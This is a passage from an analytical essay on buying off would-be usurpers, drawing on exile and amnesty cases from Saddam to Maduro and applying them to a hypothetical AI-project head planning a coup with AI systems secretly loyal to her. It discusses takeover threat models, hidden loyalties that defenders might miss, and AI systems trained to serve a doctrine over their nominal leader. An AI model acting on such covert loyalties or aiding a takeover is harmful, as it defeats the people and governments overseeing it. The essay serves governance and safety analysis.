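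Money probably wasn't the obstacle. According to a Spanish transcript that later became public, Bush told Spain's prime minister in February 2003 that Saddam had reportedly shown interest in exile if he could take $1 billion with him. In April, the US Congress approved about $79 billion for the war and related costs. Letting Saddam leave with even $10 billion would have cost far less.

Saddam had much better reason to doubt the promise. When the Spanish prime minister asked whether he would get a guarantee, Bush said no. The White House also said that American troops would enter Iraq whether or not Saddam left, so no host country could expect the United States to lose interest in him.

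Saddam also misjudged the danger. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer he had expected something like the four days of bombing Iraq survived in 1998. Former ministers and generals said he had counted on France and Russia to stop the war. A ruler who expects to survive has little reason to accept exile, even with a perfect guarantee, so either overconfidence or distrust alone was probably enough to make him refuse.

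Muammar Gaddafi of Libya received several offers of exile during the 2011 uprising. Turkey's prime minister said in June that his government had offered to help Gaddafi leave for wherever he wished, but had received no answer. Gaddafi fought on until October, when rebels captured and killed him.

Krcmaric attributes this refusal largely to the threat of prosecution. The ICC issued a warrant for Gaddafi on 27 June, and no host could credibly promise to resist Western pressure forever. Gaddafi had backed Taylor for years and had seen how Taylor's exile ended. He had also given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and some of the same Western governments were now bombing his army.

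But the warrant can't be the whole explanation. Gaddafi declared on television on 22 February that he would die in Libya as a martyr, four days before the United Nations Security Council referred the country to the ICC. Rulers who make such vows often leave anyway. But he had led Libya for 41 years and saw himself as the guide of a revolution, so an anonymous life abroad may have been worth little to him. His chances also looked good at first. By mid-March his troops had reached the edge of Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and only foreign air strikes turned them back. Refusing to leave was a reasonable gamble in March, but by August he had lost his capital and his odds were very poor.

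The most recent refusal came from Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking in 2020. He spoke by telephone with President Trump on 21 November 2025, after months of growing American pressure. According to Reuters' *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (2025), Trump refused a series of requests, which left Maduro few ways to depart under an American guarantee of safe passage.

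MercoPress (2025), a South American news agency, lists four of the requests:

- full legal amnesty for Maduro and his family
- an end to the ICC's investigation of alleged crimes against humanity
- the lifting of American sanctions on about 100 Venezuelan officials
- an interim government under his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, until new elections

Maduro mainly wanted legal safety for himself and the people around him, and did not ask for a fortune. Trump turned down most of his requests in a call of about fifteen minutes and set a deadline. Trump could not have granted some of them, because the American president has no authority over the International Criminal Court.

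Maduro rejected a second offer in late December, an ultimatum to leave for privileged exile in Turkey, according to the news site Fakti.bg, citing the *New York Times*. Turkey is not a member of the ICC, so he would have had some protection there, but it is an American ally and might have come under the same kind of pressure as Nigeria.

American troops seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew them to New York. Xinhua's *U.S. court sets June 2027 trial for Venezuelan President Maduro* (2026) reports that both have pleaded not guilty and were still in a Brooklyn jail in July. Maduro's lawyer plans to argue that a head of state is immune from prosecution.

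Overconfidence seems to explain Maduro's last refusal better than his first. Libero Reporter (2026), also drawing on the *New York Times*, says that Maduro appeared to think Trump was bluffing. But in November he had been willing to discuss leaving, and the talks failed over legal protection. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, most of whom had reasons to make the American offer look generous.

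American officials had meanwhile decided that they could work with Rodríguez. Fakti.bg reports that intermediaries had convinced them weeks earlier that she would protect American investment in Venezuelan energy. Washington was therefore ready to accept much of what Maduro had asked for in his fourth request, but without him. A power-holder who holds out for better terms risks the other side making a deal with a subordinate instead.

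### How to recognise overconfidence

A ruler who refused exile and then lost was not necessarily overconfident. A ruler with a 40 percent chance of holding on may reasonably refuse a poor offer, even though he is more likely to lose than to win. If the rebels had taken Damascus in 2013, Assad's decision to stay would now look as foolish as Saddam's, but it gave him twelve more years in power. Telling a mistake from bad luck requires evidence of what the ruler believed at the time. That evidence is fairly direct for Saddam and secondhand for Maduro, and there is very little for Gaddafi.

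Dictators are especially likely to misjudge their odds because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news. Saddam's officers, for example, exaggerated the readiness of their units. Each refusal that a ruler survives also makes the next threat seem less credible. Maduro had outlasted years of sanctions, an attempted uprising and an American campaign to recognise a rival president.

People making a threat often can't correct a target's mistaken doubts about it without harming their own position. According to Libero Reporter, the raid on Caracas was largely ready before Christmas and was then delayed until the weather was good. Showing Maduro the plan might have convinced him to leave, but he would also have learned how to defend himself. A government trying to persuade the head of the AI project that her coup would fail would have the same problem, because she could use any proof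 that it had found her hidden loyalties to work out which ones it had missed. The government might do better to ask a third party she trusts to examine the defences and tell her only the conclusion.

Advice from a capable and honest AI system could give a ruler a better estimate of his chances than frightened officers do. This would have helped in 2003, when Saddam's chances were much worse than he thought. But accurate advice would give a plotter who underestimated her chances a reason to refuse an offer.

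### Losing dictators and winning AI controllers

Almost everything known about exile concerns rulers who were in trouble. All 91 leaders whom Kubota and colleagues followed left after a coup, an uprising or some other upheaval. In Krcmaric's draft, each attempt to overthrow the government in a given year roughly doubled the leader's odds of going into exile before 1998, and multiplied them by about six afterwards. The alternative in these cases was often prison or death, so exile didn't have to be very attractive to be the better option.

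The head of the AI project may be winning when she gets her offer. Suppose that exile is worth half as much to a dictator as staying in power, that losing is worth nothing, and that he is 80 percent confident his host will keep him safe. He should leave once his chance of holding on falls below 40 percent. The project head thinks she has a 70 percent chance of success, so she should refuse the same terms. The record of exile is therefore no direct evidence that someone in her position would accept a deal.

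On the other hand, the world can offer her much more than anyone could offer Marcos. A dictator in exile keeps a small part of what he had, while she would become far richer than she is now and could stay in her own country. If she has the satiable preferences described earlier, ten galaxies would give her 96 percent of the satisfaction of owning everything. If she is 80 percent confident in the promise, the offer is worth 77 percent to her, slightly more than her gamble. No dictator has ever received such an offer, so the refusals of Saddam, Gaddafi and Maduro don't show that it would fail.

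These cases give some reason for doubt, because all three men were already rich. If they had wanted only wealth and comfort, they could have left years before anyone threatened them. Fear of prosecution explains part of their reluctance, but attachment to power probably explains some of it too. If only a tenth of what the project head wants from a coup is command over other people, the value of the ten galaxies drops to 69 percent and she should refuse.

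A losing dictator's position usually gets worse while he waits, so delay makes him more likely to accept exile. But someone whose AI systems are improving faster than her rivals' can expect to be in a stronger position next month, so a deadline will sway her only if the government can act on it before then.

Leaving the country would not disarm the project head either. A dictator who goes into exile mostly loses his army, because his soldiers start to obey someone else. But AI systems secretly loyal to the project head could keep obeying her anywhere she had a network connection, so the inspections described earlier would still be needed.

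Exile needs a host that the new government can't overpower. Russia can protect Assad because no Syrian government could take him from Moscow by force. If one state had a decisive lead in AI, there might be no country that could protect an exile from it.

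## What happened when dictators were promised immunity at home

Some rulers have given up office and stayed in their own country under a legal promise that nobody would prosecute them. This arrangement needs no foreign host, but the ruler's successors could still put him on trial, and any soldiers still loyal to him could threaten them.

### How an amnesty works and who can undo it

*Amnesty in International Relations*, by Shaw and Mallinder, defines an amnesty as a legal or policy measure that bars criminal investigations or prosecutions for specified crimes or people. A pardon usually cancels the punishment of someone already convicted. A parliament can pass an amnesty, a president can decree one, and a peace agreement can promise one that parliament later turns into law. A dictator can also grant himself one before he leaves. Many amnesties leave out the crimes that worry dictators most.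 Mallinder (2018) found that only 22 percent of amnesties in a dataset covering conflicts and peace processes grant immunity for international crimes such as genocide and war crimes.

A later parliament can usually repeal an amnesty, but repeal may not be enough to put a former ruler on trial, because in many legal systems a defendant benefits from the mildest law in force at any time since the crime. His opponents then have to show that the amnesty was void from the start, for instance because it violated the constitution or a treaty. Yemen's parliament tried to prevent this in 2012 by stating in President Ali Abdullah Saleh's immunity law that nobody could annul it or appeal against it. But Human Rights Watch (2012) pointed out that Yemen's constitution lets the Supreme Court strike down unconstitutional laws, a power that an ordinary law could hardly remove.

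Courts abroad have even less reason to respect an amnesty, since it is one state's decision about its own prosecutions. Under universal jurisdiction, a country may try crimes such as torture regardless of where they happened or who committed them. The United Nations Convention against Torture requires its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty doesn't guarantee that the court will respect national amnesties. Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003) note in *Trials and Errors* that the Security Council can postpone a case there, but only for a year at a time. So a government can promise a ruler immunity from its own prosecutors, and perhaps from its successors' if they agree, but not from foreign or international prosecutors.

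### Pinochet's protections in Chile

Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in September 1973, and his government killed or secretly abducted more than 3,000 people. In April 1978 it decreed an amnesty for crimes committed between the coup and 10 March 1978. Under American pressure, it excluded the 1976 car bombing that killed an exiled Chilean minister in Washington.

Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and left the presidency in March 1990. His own constitution allowed him to command the army for another eight years and then sit in the senate for life, with a legislator's protection from prosecution. The elected government kept to these terms, partly out of fear. Pinochet had warned in 1989 that the rule of law would end if anyone touched one of his men. In 1990 he put the army on alert during an investigation into the army's payments to his son. In 1993, soldiers in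 combat dress gathered near the presidential palace when the affair came up again, and the government eventually had the case closed.

Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998. British police arrested him in London that October at a Spanish judge's request. The 1978 amnesty played little part in the case, because his lawyers relied mainly on the immunity that international law gives former heads of state for official acts. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this immunity didn't cover torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the torture convention. The remaining charges therefore dated from the end of 1988 or later, a decade after the period the amnesty covered. Britain released him on health grounds in March 2000.

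Chile's elected government had asked Britain to send Pinochet home, so it was still honouring its side of the bargain. But Chilean judges were becoming bolder. They reasoned that when soldiers had abducted someone whose body was never found, the kidnapping was still going on, so it had continued past the amnesty's cut-off date. The Supreme Court removed his immunity as a senator in August 2000. Two years later it found him unfit for trial because of dementia. He died in 2006, aged 91, facing several prosecutions but never convicted.

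Long delays were almost as good as a kept promise for a man who left office at 74. But the head of the AI project might hope to live for centuries, so she couldn't count on illness or death to end the case against her.

### Argentina's amnesties

Argentina's military rulers were much weaker when they left. They had kidnapped and killed thousands of people after taking power in 1976, and had lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. In September 1983, a few weeks before elections, they granted themselves amnesty. The new Congress annulled it that December. In 1985 a civilian court convicted five former junta members and sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

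Lower-ranking officers then won the protection their commanders had failed to get. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop Law, which gave victims and prosecutors 60 days to bring new cases. It was meant to wind down the trials but set off a rush of accusations. Officers mutinied at Easter 1987, and that June Congress passed the Due Obedience Law, which protected lower-ranking soldiers on the ground that they had followed orders. President Carlos Menem pardoned other officers in 1989 and the imprisoned junta leaders in 1990. Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Behind Bars and Bargains*, count eight Argentine amnesties between 1983 and 1990, each of which covered more people or closed gaps in the earlier ones.

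The officers had already lost power when these laws were passed, so the laws secured an end to mutinies rather than a handover of power. They lasted roughly as long as the army remained dangerous. Menem put down the last serious mutiny in December 1990, then cut the army's budget and ended conscription. Congress annulled the Full Stop and Due Obedience laws in August 2003. The Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2005 and threw out pardons for junta leaders two years later. Argentine courts have since convicted more than 1,100 people. Videla, who died in prison in 2013, had spent some time under arrest even before the laws fell, because they never covered the theft of prisoners' babies.

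By then, breaking the promise did Argentina little harm. The officers who might once have led a coup were old or retired, and no coup followed.

### Saleh's immunity and return to war

Saleh's deal is the closest of the three to a buy-off, because he received immunity explicitly in exchange for giving up power. Mass protests against his 33-year rule began in early 2011, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that security forces and gangs killed 270 protesters and bystanders that year. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies led by Saudi Arabia, proposed that he hand power to his vice-president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi. Saleh backed out several times before signing in November. The United States and Saudi Arabia supported the plan because they feared al-Qaeda would exploit a collapse, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Yemen grants immunity to President and aides*.

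Under the deal, the opposition joined a government of national unity, and Saleh kept the title of honorary president until an election in February 2012, as Common Dreams (2012) reported. Hadi was the only candidate. On 21 January 2012 parliament, which Saleh's party dominated, passed the immunity law. It gave Saleh "complete immunity from legal and judicial prosecution", according to Amnesty International's *Immunity law deals blow to victims of abuses* (2012). People who had worked for him received immunity only for politically motivated crimes.

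The deal left Saleh in Yemen, at the head of the largest party. His son commanded the Republican Guard, the country's best-equipped force, and other relatives ran security units. Hadi abolished the Guard at the end of 2012 and sent the son abroad as an ambassador, but many of its soldiers remained loyal to the family. UN Tribune's *Latest Panel of Experts Report on Yemen* reports that the United Nations panel estimated Saleh's wealth at $60 billion, compared with a national output of $35 billion in 2014.

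He used these advantages to return to war beside the Houthis, a northern rebel movement he had fought as president between 2004 and 2010. The Houthis took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014, and units loyal to Saleh stood aside or helped them. The Security Council froze his assets that November. Hadi fled in early 2015, and a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen observed Houthi forces merging that year with the remnants of units that Saleh and his family had commanded. In December 2017 Saleh turned against the Houthis and offered to talk to the Saudis. Houthi fighters killed him two days later.

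The Yemeni government had not prosecuted Saleh before he turned on it, so he wasn't responding to a broken promise. He may have feared that the government would break its promise later, since Hadi was dismantling the Saleh family's hold on the army. But he was safe, still at home, and far richer than anyone needs to be. If he was selfish, what he wanted for himself apparently included ruling Yemen or having his son rule it.

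The deal did bring a transfer of power and perhaps three years without full-scale civil war. It is hard to say how much Saleh contributed to the later war, since the Houthis had their own aims and never accepted the settlement. The United Nations estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, more than half of them from indirect causes such as hunger and disease. Even if Saleh's help to the Houthis caused only a small share of those deaths, the negotiators made a grave mistake when they gave him immunity without taking away his troops.

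### Leaving a ruler weak but safe

Snyder and Vinjamuri recommend offering a dangerous former ruler a deal that leaves him "weak but secure", so that he is unable to seize power again and has no need to. But for most former rulers, security has come from strength. Pinochet was safest while he commanded the army, and police arrested him seven months after he gave up that command. Argentina's officers won their immunity by mutiny and lost it once they could no longer mutiny. Saleh had enough power to deter his successors, but also enough to help overthrow them.

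The same conflict would arise in a settlement with the head of the AI project. Suppose again that she has satiable preferences and a 70 percent chance of taking over, and that the government offers her ten galaxies and immunity. If she has to hand over every system, she thinks the promise has a 60 percent chance of lasting. The offer is then worth 58 percent as much to her as owning everything, so she prefers a coup. If the government lets her keep enough systems to make arresting her dangerous, her confidence might rise to 90 percent and the value of the offer to 87 percent. She would then accept, but the systems she kept might give her a 20 percent chance of taking over later.

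The government may still be better off, since 20 percent is much less than 70. She has no reason to attempt a coup while she trusts the promise. But if she came to think the promise had less than about a one-in-five chance of lasting, a coup would again be her best option. The power she keeps is therefore most dangerous when a court or a new government begins to question the deal. Someone who wants power for its own sake, as Saleh seems to have done, might use it even if nobody questioned the deal.

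Sierra Leone's 1999 peace agreement neither ended the war nor protected the rebel leader Foday Sankoh from prosecution. It gave him an amnesty and put him in charge of the country's diamond mining. His movement kept its weapons, and in 2000 it resumed the war and took hundreds of United Nations peacekeepers hostage. The government then arrested him, and a United Nations-backed court charged him with war crimes despite the amnesty. He died in custody in 2003.

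El Salvador's settlement came closer to leaving officers weak but secure. A United Nations-brokered agreement in 1992 rebuilt the army, the police and other institutions. In 1993 a truth commission named officers and judges it blamed for wartime atrocities, and the government passed an amnesty within days. Snyder and Vinjamuri think the amnesty was crucial to keeping the army and the courts in the peace process. Officers lost much of their power over civilian life and didn't return to war. The Supreme Court struck down the amnesty in 2016.

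Snyder and Vinjamuri argue that an amnesty should give a country time to build impartial courts and a state that obeys the law. But those institutions are the best able to annul the amnesty later, as they did in Argentina and El Salvador and partly did in Chile. The settlement therefore becomes less secure for the ruler who accepted it as it works better for everyone else. A ruler who understands this has a reason to ask for weak courts as well as immunity, or to keep some soldiers.

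The form of a ruler's remaining power also seems to matter. Pinochet's power came mostly from his office and from a constitution that made reforms hard to pass. He could use it to block and intimidate the government, but it had an end date, and the army was a professional institution that passed to a new commander. Saleh's power came from relatives, payments and personal loyalty, none of which ended with his presidency. AI systems secretly loyal to the project head would resemble Saleh's guards. A temporary seat on a board that can veto certain decisions would be more like Pinochet's senate seat, and much less dangerous.

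### What studies of amnesties have found

Three men and a handful of armies are too few to show how amnesties usually work out. Snyder and Vinjamuri examined 32 civil wars between 1989 and 2003 and judged the outcomes by standard ratings of democracy and civil liberties. They list nine successes, in which peace held, abuses fell and democracy improved substantially. Five involved an amnesty or an unspoken decision not to prosecute, and four involved trials or truth commissions without an amnesty. That count hardly favours either approach, and their preference for amnesties depends more on their reading of individual cases, in which trials seemed to help only where the accused were already weak and the courts already worked.

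One of their successes looks less secure now. Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels forgave each other's crimes in 1992, and the peace lasted two decades. But Renamo's leader had kept an armed guard, and fighting broke out again in 2013. Parliament passed another amnesty the following year.

Dancy's *Deals with the Devil?* (2018) used a much larger sample, covering all amnesties connected with civil wars since 1946. It found that amnesties help resolve wars only when they come after the fighting has stopped, and that they work better as part of a peace agreement. Amnesties that cover serious human rights violations had no observable effect on peace. Dancy's *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace* adds that 60 percent of the amnesties came during the fighting, and that these were associated with longer wars. He attributes this to rebels seeing such offers as a trick or a sign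 of weakness.

The result for serious violations is the most relevant to dictators and the least certain. Only 77 of the 297 laws explicitly covered such crimes. If the usual proportion of these came after the fighting, Dancy had only about 30 to study and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Governments may also grant the broadest amnesties in the hardest cases. Dancy tried to allow for this, but no statistical model can fully correct for it.

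Civil-war amnesties also differ from a deal with one ruler. They often cover thousands of fighters, and can succeed even if a rebellion's leader refuses, by drawing away enough fighters to weaken it. A government usually offers them to people outside the state, whereas a dictator already controls the state, may write his own amnesty, and can block the transition by himself. But a deal with one person is easier to tailor, and the government has only one person to watch afterwards.

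Dancy and colleagues' study is more directly relevant to rulers. It covers 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010, and counts only amnesties that protected agents of the previous regime. Forty-one of the new regimes had such an amnesty, 66 prosecuted someone, and 28 did both. The study compares each country with itself over time and gives more weight to comparisons between similar transitions.

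Prosecutions were associated with less torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. On a scale from 0 to 8, ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points, and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6. Amnesties made no clear difference to these abuses, but each was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points on a similar scale for civil and political rights, such as free speech and fair elections. These effects are small compared with the outbreak of a civil war, which was associated with a drop of about 1.4 points on the first scale.

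The study also tested Snyder and Vinjamuri's warning that trials provoke atrocities. It found no sign that prosecutions led to more mass killing of civilians in the following year. This is evidence against the warning, but officials may avoid the trials most likely to provoke atrocities, and those trials would then be missing from the data. After Bosnia's war, for example, peacekeepers left the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić at large for years, partly for fear of a violent reaction.

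A larger gap is that the study covers only countries that had already begun to democratise. It can compare countries after transitions with and without an amnesty, but it can't show how many dictators stepped down because they were promised one, or how many stayed because they weren't. No study has measured this, although it matters most for judging a buy-off offer.

### Justice for the victims

The people wronged by an amnesty rarely get to negotiate it. Thousands of Yemenis marched against Saleh's immunity, and the law left the families of the dead unable to bring him to trial in their own country. Human Rights Watch said the law sent the message that killing people who express dissent has no consequences. Sarah Leah Whitson, its Middle East director at the time, said the Yemeni government should investigate senior officials linked to serious crimes instead of protecting them. On this view,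 the right to see a murderer tried belongs to the victims, and no president or foreign mediator has the authority to trade it away.

Supporters of prosecution also say it protects people from future abuses. The findings of Dancy and colleagues give this some support, and Argentina has had no coup since its trials. A trial can also establish publicly what happened and who ordered it, which an amnesty may leave in dispute for decades. Leniency might encourage future dictators, which is a reason for caution even when a particular deal looks good.

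Defenders of amnesty reply that refusing a deal also has victims. A ruler who must choose between prison and fighting on will probably fight, and the people who die in the extra months of war have rights too. Snyder and Vinjamuri put most weight on this point, and think a country should prosecute when it is strong enough to do so safely. The argument is strongest when the ruler could otherwise stay in power and the amnesty would remove him. It is weak when he is about to fall anyway, or when he keeps his army, as Saleh largely did. Then the victims lose the chance to see him tried and may get little peace in exchange.

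Some settlements have reduced the conflict without removing it. South Africa gave amnesty for political crimes under apartheid only to people who applied individually and told the whole truth about what they had done. According to survey research that Snyder and Vinjamuri cite, South Africans thought the amnesty necessary but unfair. They saw it as less unfair when victims' families could speak, when apologies seemed sincere, and when victims received compensation. Vinjamuri (2017) would accept compromises on justice only if they have a reasonable prospect of bringing peace and strong support among the people most affected by the violence. Yemen's deal would have had trouble meeting the second condition. A power-holder promised an enormous fortune could at least be required to compensate victims from it.

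The conflict is much milder if the offer comes before anyone has been hurt. Immunity for the head of the AI project would then cover conspiracy and perhaps some illegal training of AI systems, and no bereaved families would be denied justice. Foreign courts would have little reason to pursue her, since universal jurisdiction covers crimes like torture, not a plot that was never carried out. The promise could also exclude any killing, including killing by systems she had failed to disclose. That exclusion wouldn't put her at risk if she had handed over everything, and it would let the government prosecute her if she came back as Saleh did.

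## Why a share does not satisfy someone who wants the world to follow a cause

The offers described so far consist of things a person can enjoy privately, such as safety, money, a long life and freedom from prosecution. Suppose someone in the project head's position wants the whole world to live by a religious or political doctrine. He has the same 70 percent chance of taking over, and the government offers him ten galaxies and immunity. He may turn the offer down even if he trusts the promise completely and knows his odds exactly.

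*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) describes the people least likely to be satisfied with a share. They combine three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Someone may have one trait without the others. For example, a Nazi who held his racial beliefs only tentatively could still change his mind.

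A believer may refuse a settlement for any of four reasons. His goal may grow with the resources available, it may depend on how everyone else lives, he may regard any bargain over it as betrayal, or his followers may punish him for settling. A larger offer can overcome only some of these obstacles.

### A goal that grows with resources

Someone who wants comfort eventually runs out of things to buy, but someone who wants as many people as possible to worship his god can always use more resources, because another galaxy could hold trillions more worshippers. The same is true of many benign moral goals, such as creating as much happiness as possible. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics are especially likely to pursue such a goal to its extreme, whereas most people compromise and do what is convenient. Osama bin Laden, for example, wanted a global caliphate, and many communists wanted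 a world revolution.

If each new convert matters as much to the believer as the last, he has the linear preferences described earlier and should want 70 percent of everything. He is therefore very hard to buy off, but a deal is still possible.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes people who would be even harder to satisfy, because each addition to their share is worth more to them than the last. One example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would produce only a quarter of the possible value, so this person would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. If he had a 70 percent chance of getting everything, he would want a guaranteed share of at least about 84 percent to give it up. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. But a doctrine could make its followers similarly hard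 to satisfy if it taught that paradise would arrive only once nearly everyone had converted.

### Other people's freedom as a loss

An egoist has no reason to care what people do in galaxies she doesn't own. But many doctrines have rules for everyone, and a believer who thinks blasphemy or private property is evil will think so wherever it occurs. If he accepts a share, he agrees to let the evil continue everywhere else.

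Althaus and his co-authors call preferences "fussy" if very few possible worlds would satisfy them. They mention a strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda. The group banned *The Smurfs*, partly because it suspected a Western plot to promote sexual freedom. Someone with such views might regard a galaxy full of happy, free people as an abomination, and everyone else would probably want to fill their own share with such people.

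The table below compares three people who each have a 70 percent chance of taking over and assign a value of 1 to getting everything. The egoist has the satiable preferences described earlier, so a ten-billionth of everything would half satisfy her. The expansionist believer values every converted region equally and assigns no value to the rest. The intolerant believer also values converted regions equally, but counts each unconverted region as a loss of the same size. A share s is therefore worth s − (1 − s) to him, and a failed coup, which leaves everything unconverted, is worth −1.

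| Outcome | Egoist | Expansionist believer | Intolerant believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting a coup | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| One galaxy | 0.71 | almost 0 | almost −1 |
| 1% of everything | almost 1 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| Half of everything | almost 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% of everything | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The egoist should accept one galaxy. Both believers should refuse 1 percent of everything (40 million galaxies), and even half, but each would settle for 70 percent.

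Intolerance doesn't raise the share a believer demands, because a failed coup would also leave the world unconverted, so he can't escape that loss by gambling. He would demand more if he could escape it another way, such as by destroying everything after a failed coup. An empty universe contains no unbelievers, so it is worth 0 to him, which is better than the −1 of an unconverted world. The gamble would then be worth 0.70, and he would want a share of at least 85 percent. He would also prefer an empty universe to any settlement that gave him less than half.

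Althaus and his co-authors point out that the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. Very few people would go that far. But for someone with such views, abundance makes a settlement less attractive, because a richer rest of the world can support more unbelievers.

Some believers also want unbelievers to suffer. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common such wishes are. Some respondents agreed that humanity should build a hell, if none existed, so that evil people would suffer there forever. Some chose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and some said that at least 1 percent of humanity, or more than 80 million people, deserved this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents gave all three answers, compared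 with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These percentages call for a lot of caution because they cover only 1,084 respondents, about a third of the total. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, didn't report answering honestly, gave no valid age, or gave percentages that strongly contradicted each other. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample passed these checks, and many who passed were still inconsistent. Fifty-one percent of them wanted to create hell, but only about 11 percent also gave the other two answers.

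The samples came from online panels, which don't represent whole countries, and the questions may have meant different things in different languages. Respondents hurrying through a paid survey may have wanted only to express disapproval of evil people. The results were similar but slightly less punitive under a stricter filter, which left 748 respondents.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about how many people would actually build a hell. It also didn't measure whether respondents would give up the idea in return for something else, which matters most for a buy-off. Support for creating hell correlated modestly (about 0.37) with agreement that society should always enforce the respondent's own core beliefs.

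Even a small number of such people would be a serious problem if one of them had a chance of taking over. The ban on torture discussed earlier would remove his main reason for wanting a share. Without the ban, the rest of the world would give him a place to carry out the punishment.

### Things that believers will not divide or sell

Two sides can't split something that loses its value when divided. Althaus and his co-authors give the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, the holiest site in Judaism, where the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands. If each side insists on sole sovereignty, no border can satisfy both. They can still divide the use of such a place. An Islamic trust runs the compound while Israel controls security, although disputes over this arrangement have often turned violent. A doctrine that requires a single law for all humanity is harder to accommodate,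 because its believers would still have failed if they had 99 percent of the world.

A sacred value creates a different difficulty, because the believer regards trading away any part of it as a betrayal, even though it may be easy to divide. Suppose the intolerant believer in the table attaches a cost of 0.6 to signing away any part of the world. A 90 percent share is then worth only 0.2 to him, which is less than the 0.4 he expects from a coup. Even a 99.9 percent share is worth slightly less than the coup. Offering more doesn't solve this, because the cost comes from making a bargain at all. Experiments discussed in the next section suggest that offering money can make such people less willing to compromise.

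Religious rewards can have the same effect. If a believer expects eternal paradise for fighting and eternal punishment for giving in, no finite amount of wealth can outweigh them. He would also reject the lottery that Powell suggests for indivisible prizes, because he could not agree in advance to accept a result that went against God's law.

Some sacred values hardly hinder a settlement. A person may refuse to let anyone be tortured, whatever he is offered, and the world could satisfy him completely while people lived in very different ways. Althaus and his co-authors contrast this with a sacred demand that people obey a long list of dogmas, which rules out most of the ways others might want to live. Tomasik adds that people seem more willing to give up one sacred thing for another. A believer who would never sell a holy place might give up his claim to it in return for recognition of his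 claim to another.

### Followers who punish a settlement

A leader may be willing to settle when his followers are not. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, and Islamist militants killed him two years later. In 1995 Yigal Amir, a Jewish extremist, killed Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin for being willing to give up land that Amir believed God had promised to the Jews. Neither victim led his killer's movement. A leader who did would be in even more danger, since his bodyguards might share the killer's beliefs.

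Competition inside a movement can make it more dangerous over time for a leader to settle. Members try to outdo one another in devotion, and each has to be more extreme than the last to stand out. Althaus and his co-authors call this a purity spiral, and they see it in the Terror of the French Revolution and in Mao's Cultural Revolution. A leader who proposes a compromise during such a spiral gives ambitious deputies a reason to denounce him.

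Even a leader who secretly cares only about himself might refuse a share, because his followers might kill him for settling. Suppose he has a 70 percent chance of taking over and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his own side will kill him if he settles. He is then no more likely to live to enjoy his share than to take over, so no share is large enough. The government could do more for him by offering protection from his followers than by offering a larger share.

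AI could make settling safer for a leader, because one who relies on machines for power has fewer zealots to fear. This would help only if the machines obeyed him personally. AI systems trained to serve the doctrine might treat his settlement as treason, and they would be harder to bribe than the careerists in a human movement.

### Values that can share the same resources

Whether two sides can both be satisfied depends on how much each wants and how well their goals fit together. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call two sets of values resource-compatible if some way of using the same resources almost fully satisfies both. This can be true even if each side thinks the other's favourite use of the resources is nearly worthless.

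In one example, some people care only about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom. If they divided the universe equally, each group would get half of what it wanted. They could instead build a single society whose members were both blissful and wise. If that society were 90 percent as good by each group's standards as one designed for that group alone, both would get 90 percent of what they wanted, even if neither had diminishing returns.

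Worshippers of two different gods are much worse placed to make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that nobody can worship both gods at once, so no shared activity would satisfy both groups. If both groups have linear preferences and are equally strong, an equal split gives each 50 percent, exactly what it would expect from fighting if fighting wasted no resources. Either group might gain more from trading with an environmentalist, who has no interest in worship, than from trading with the other, so groups whose values look similar may have the least to offer each other.

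War usually destroys things, which should give the two groups a reason to make peace. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, each would expect to get 45 percent from fighting, so both should prefer an equal split. But this reason disappears if each group minds the other's worship as much as it values its own. Whenever one side gains a region, the other then loses the same amount, so their payoffs add up to zero. A settlement can't make both better off than even a very destructive war, because each side counts the destruction of the other's temples as a gain.

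Nazism was even more directly incompatible with other people's values. Its doctrine required the elimination of the Jews, so no arrangement could have satisfied both Nazis and Jews. A larger universe would not have helped, because the Nazis objected to Jews existing anywhere.

Selfish people can have incompatible wants too. A sadist may have no doctrine, but he enjoys exactly what his victims want to prevent. In the discussion of an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus contrasts such people with those who are purely selfish and merely indifferent to suffering. In return for some of an altruist's resources, an indifferent person might train AI systems in a slightly less efficient way that caused the systems much less suffering. Altruists would find it much harder to make such a trade with someone who wanted the suffering.

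### Whether conquerors are easier to bargain with

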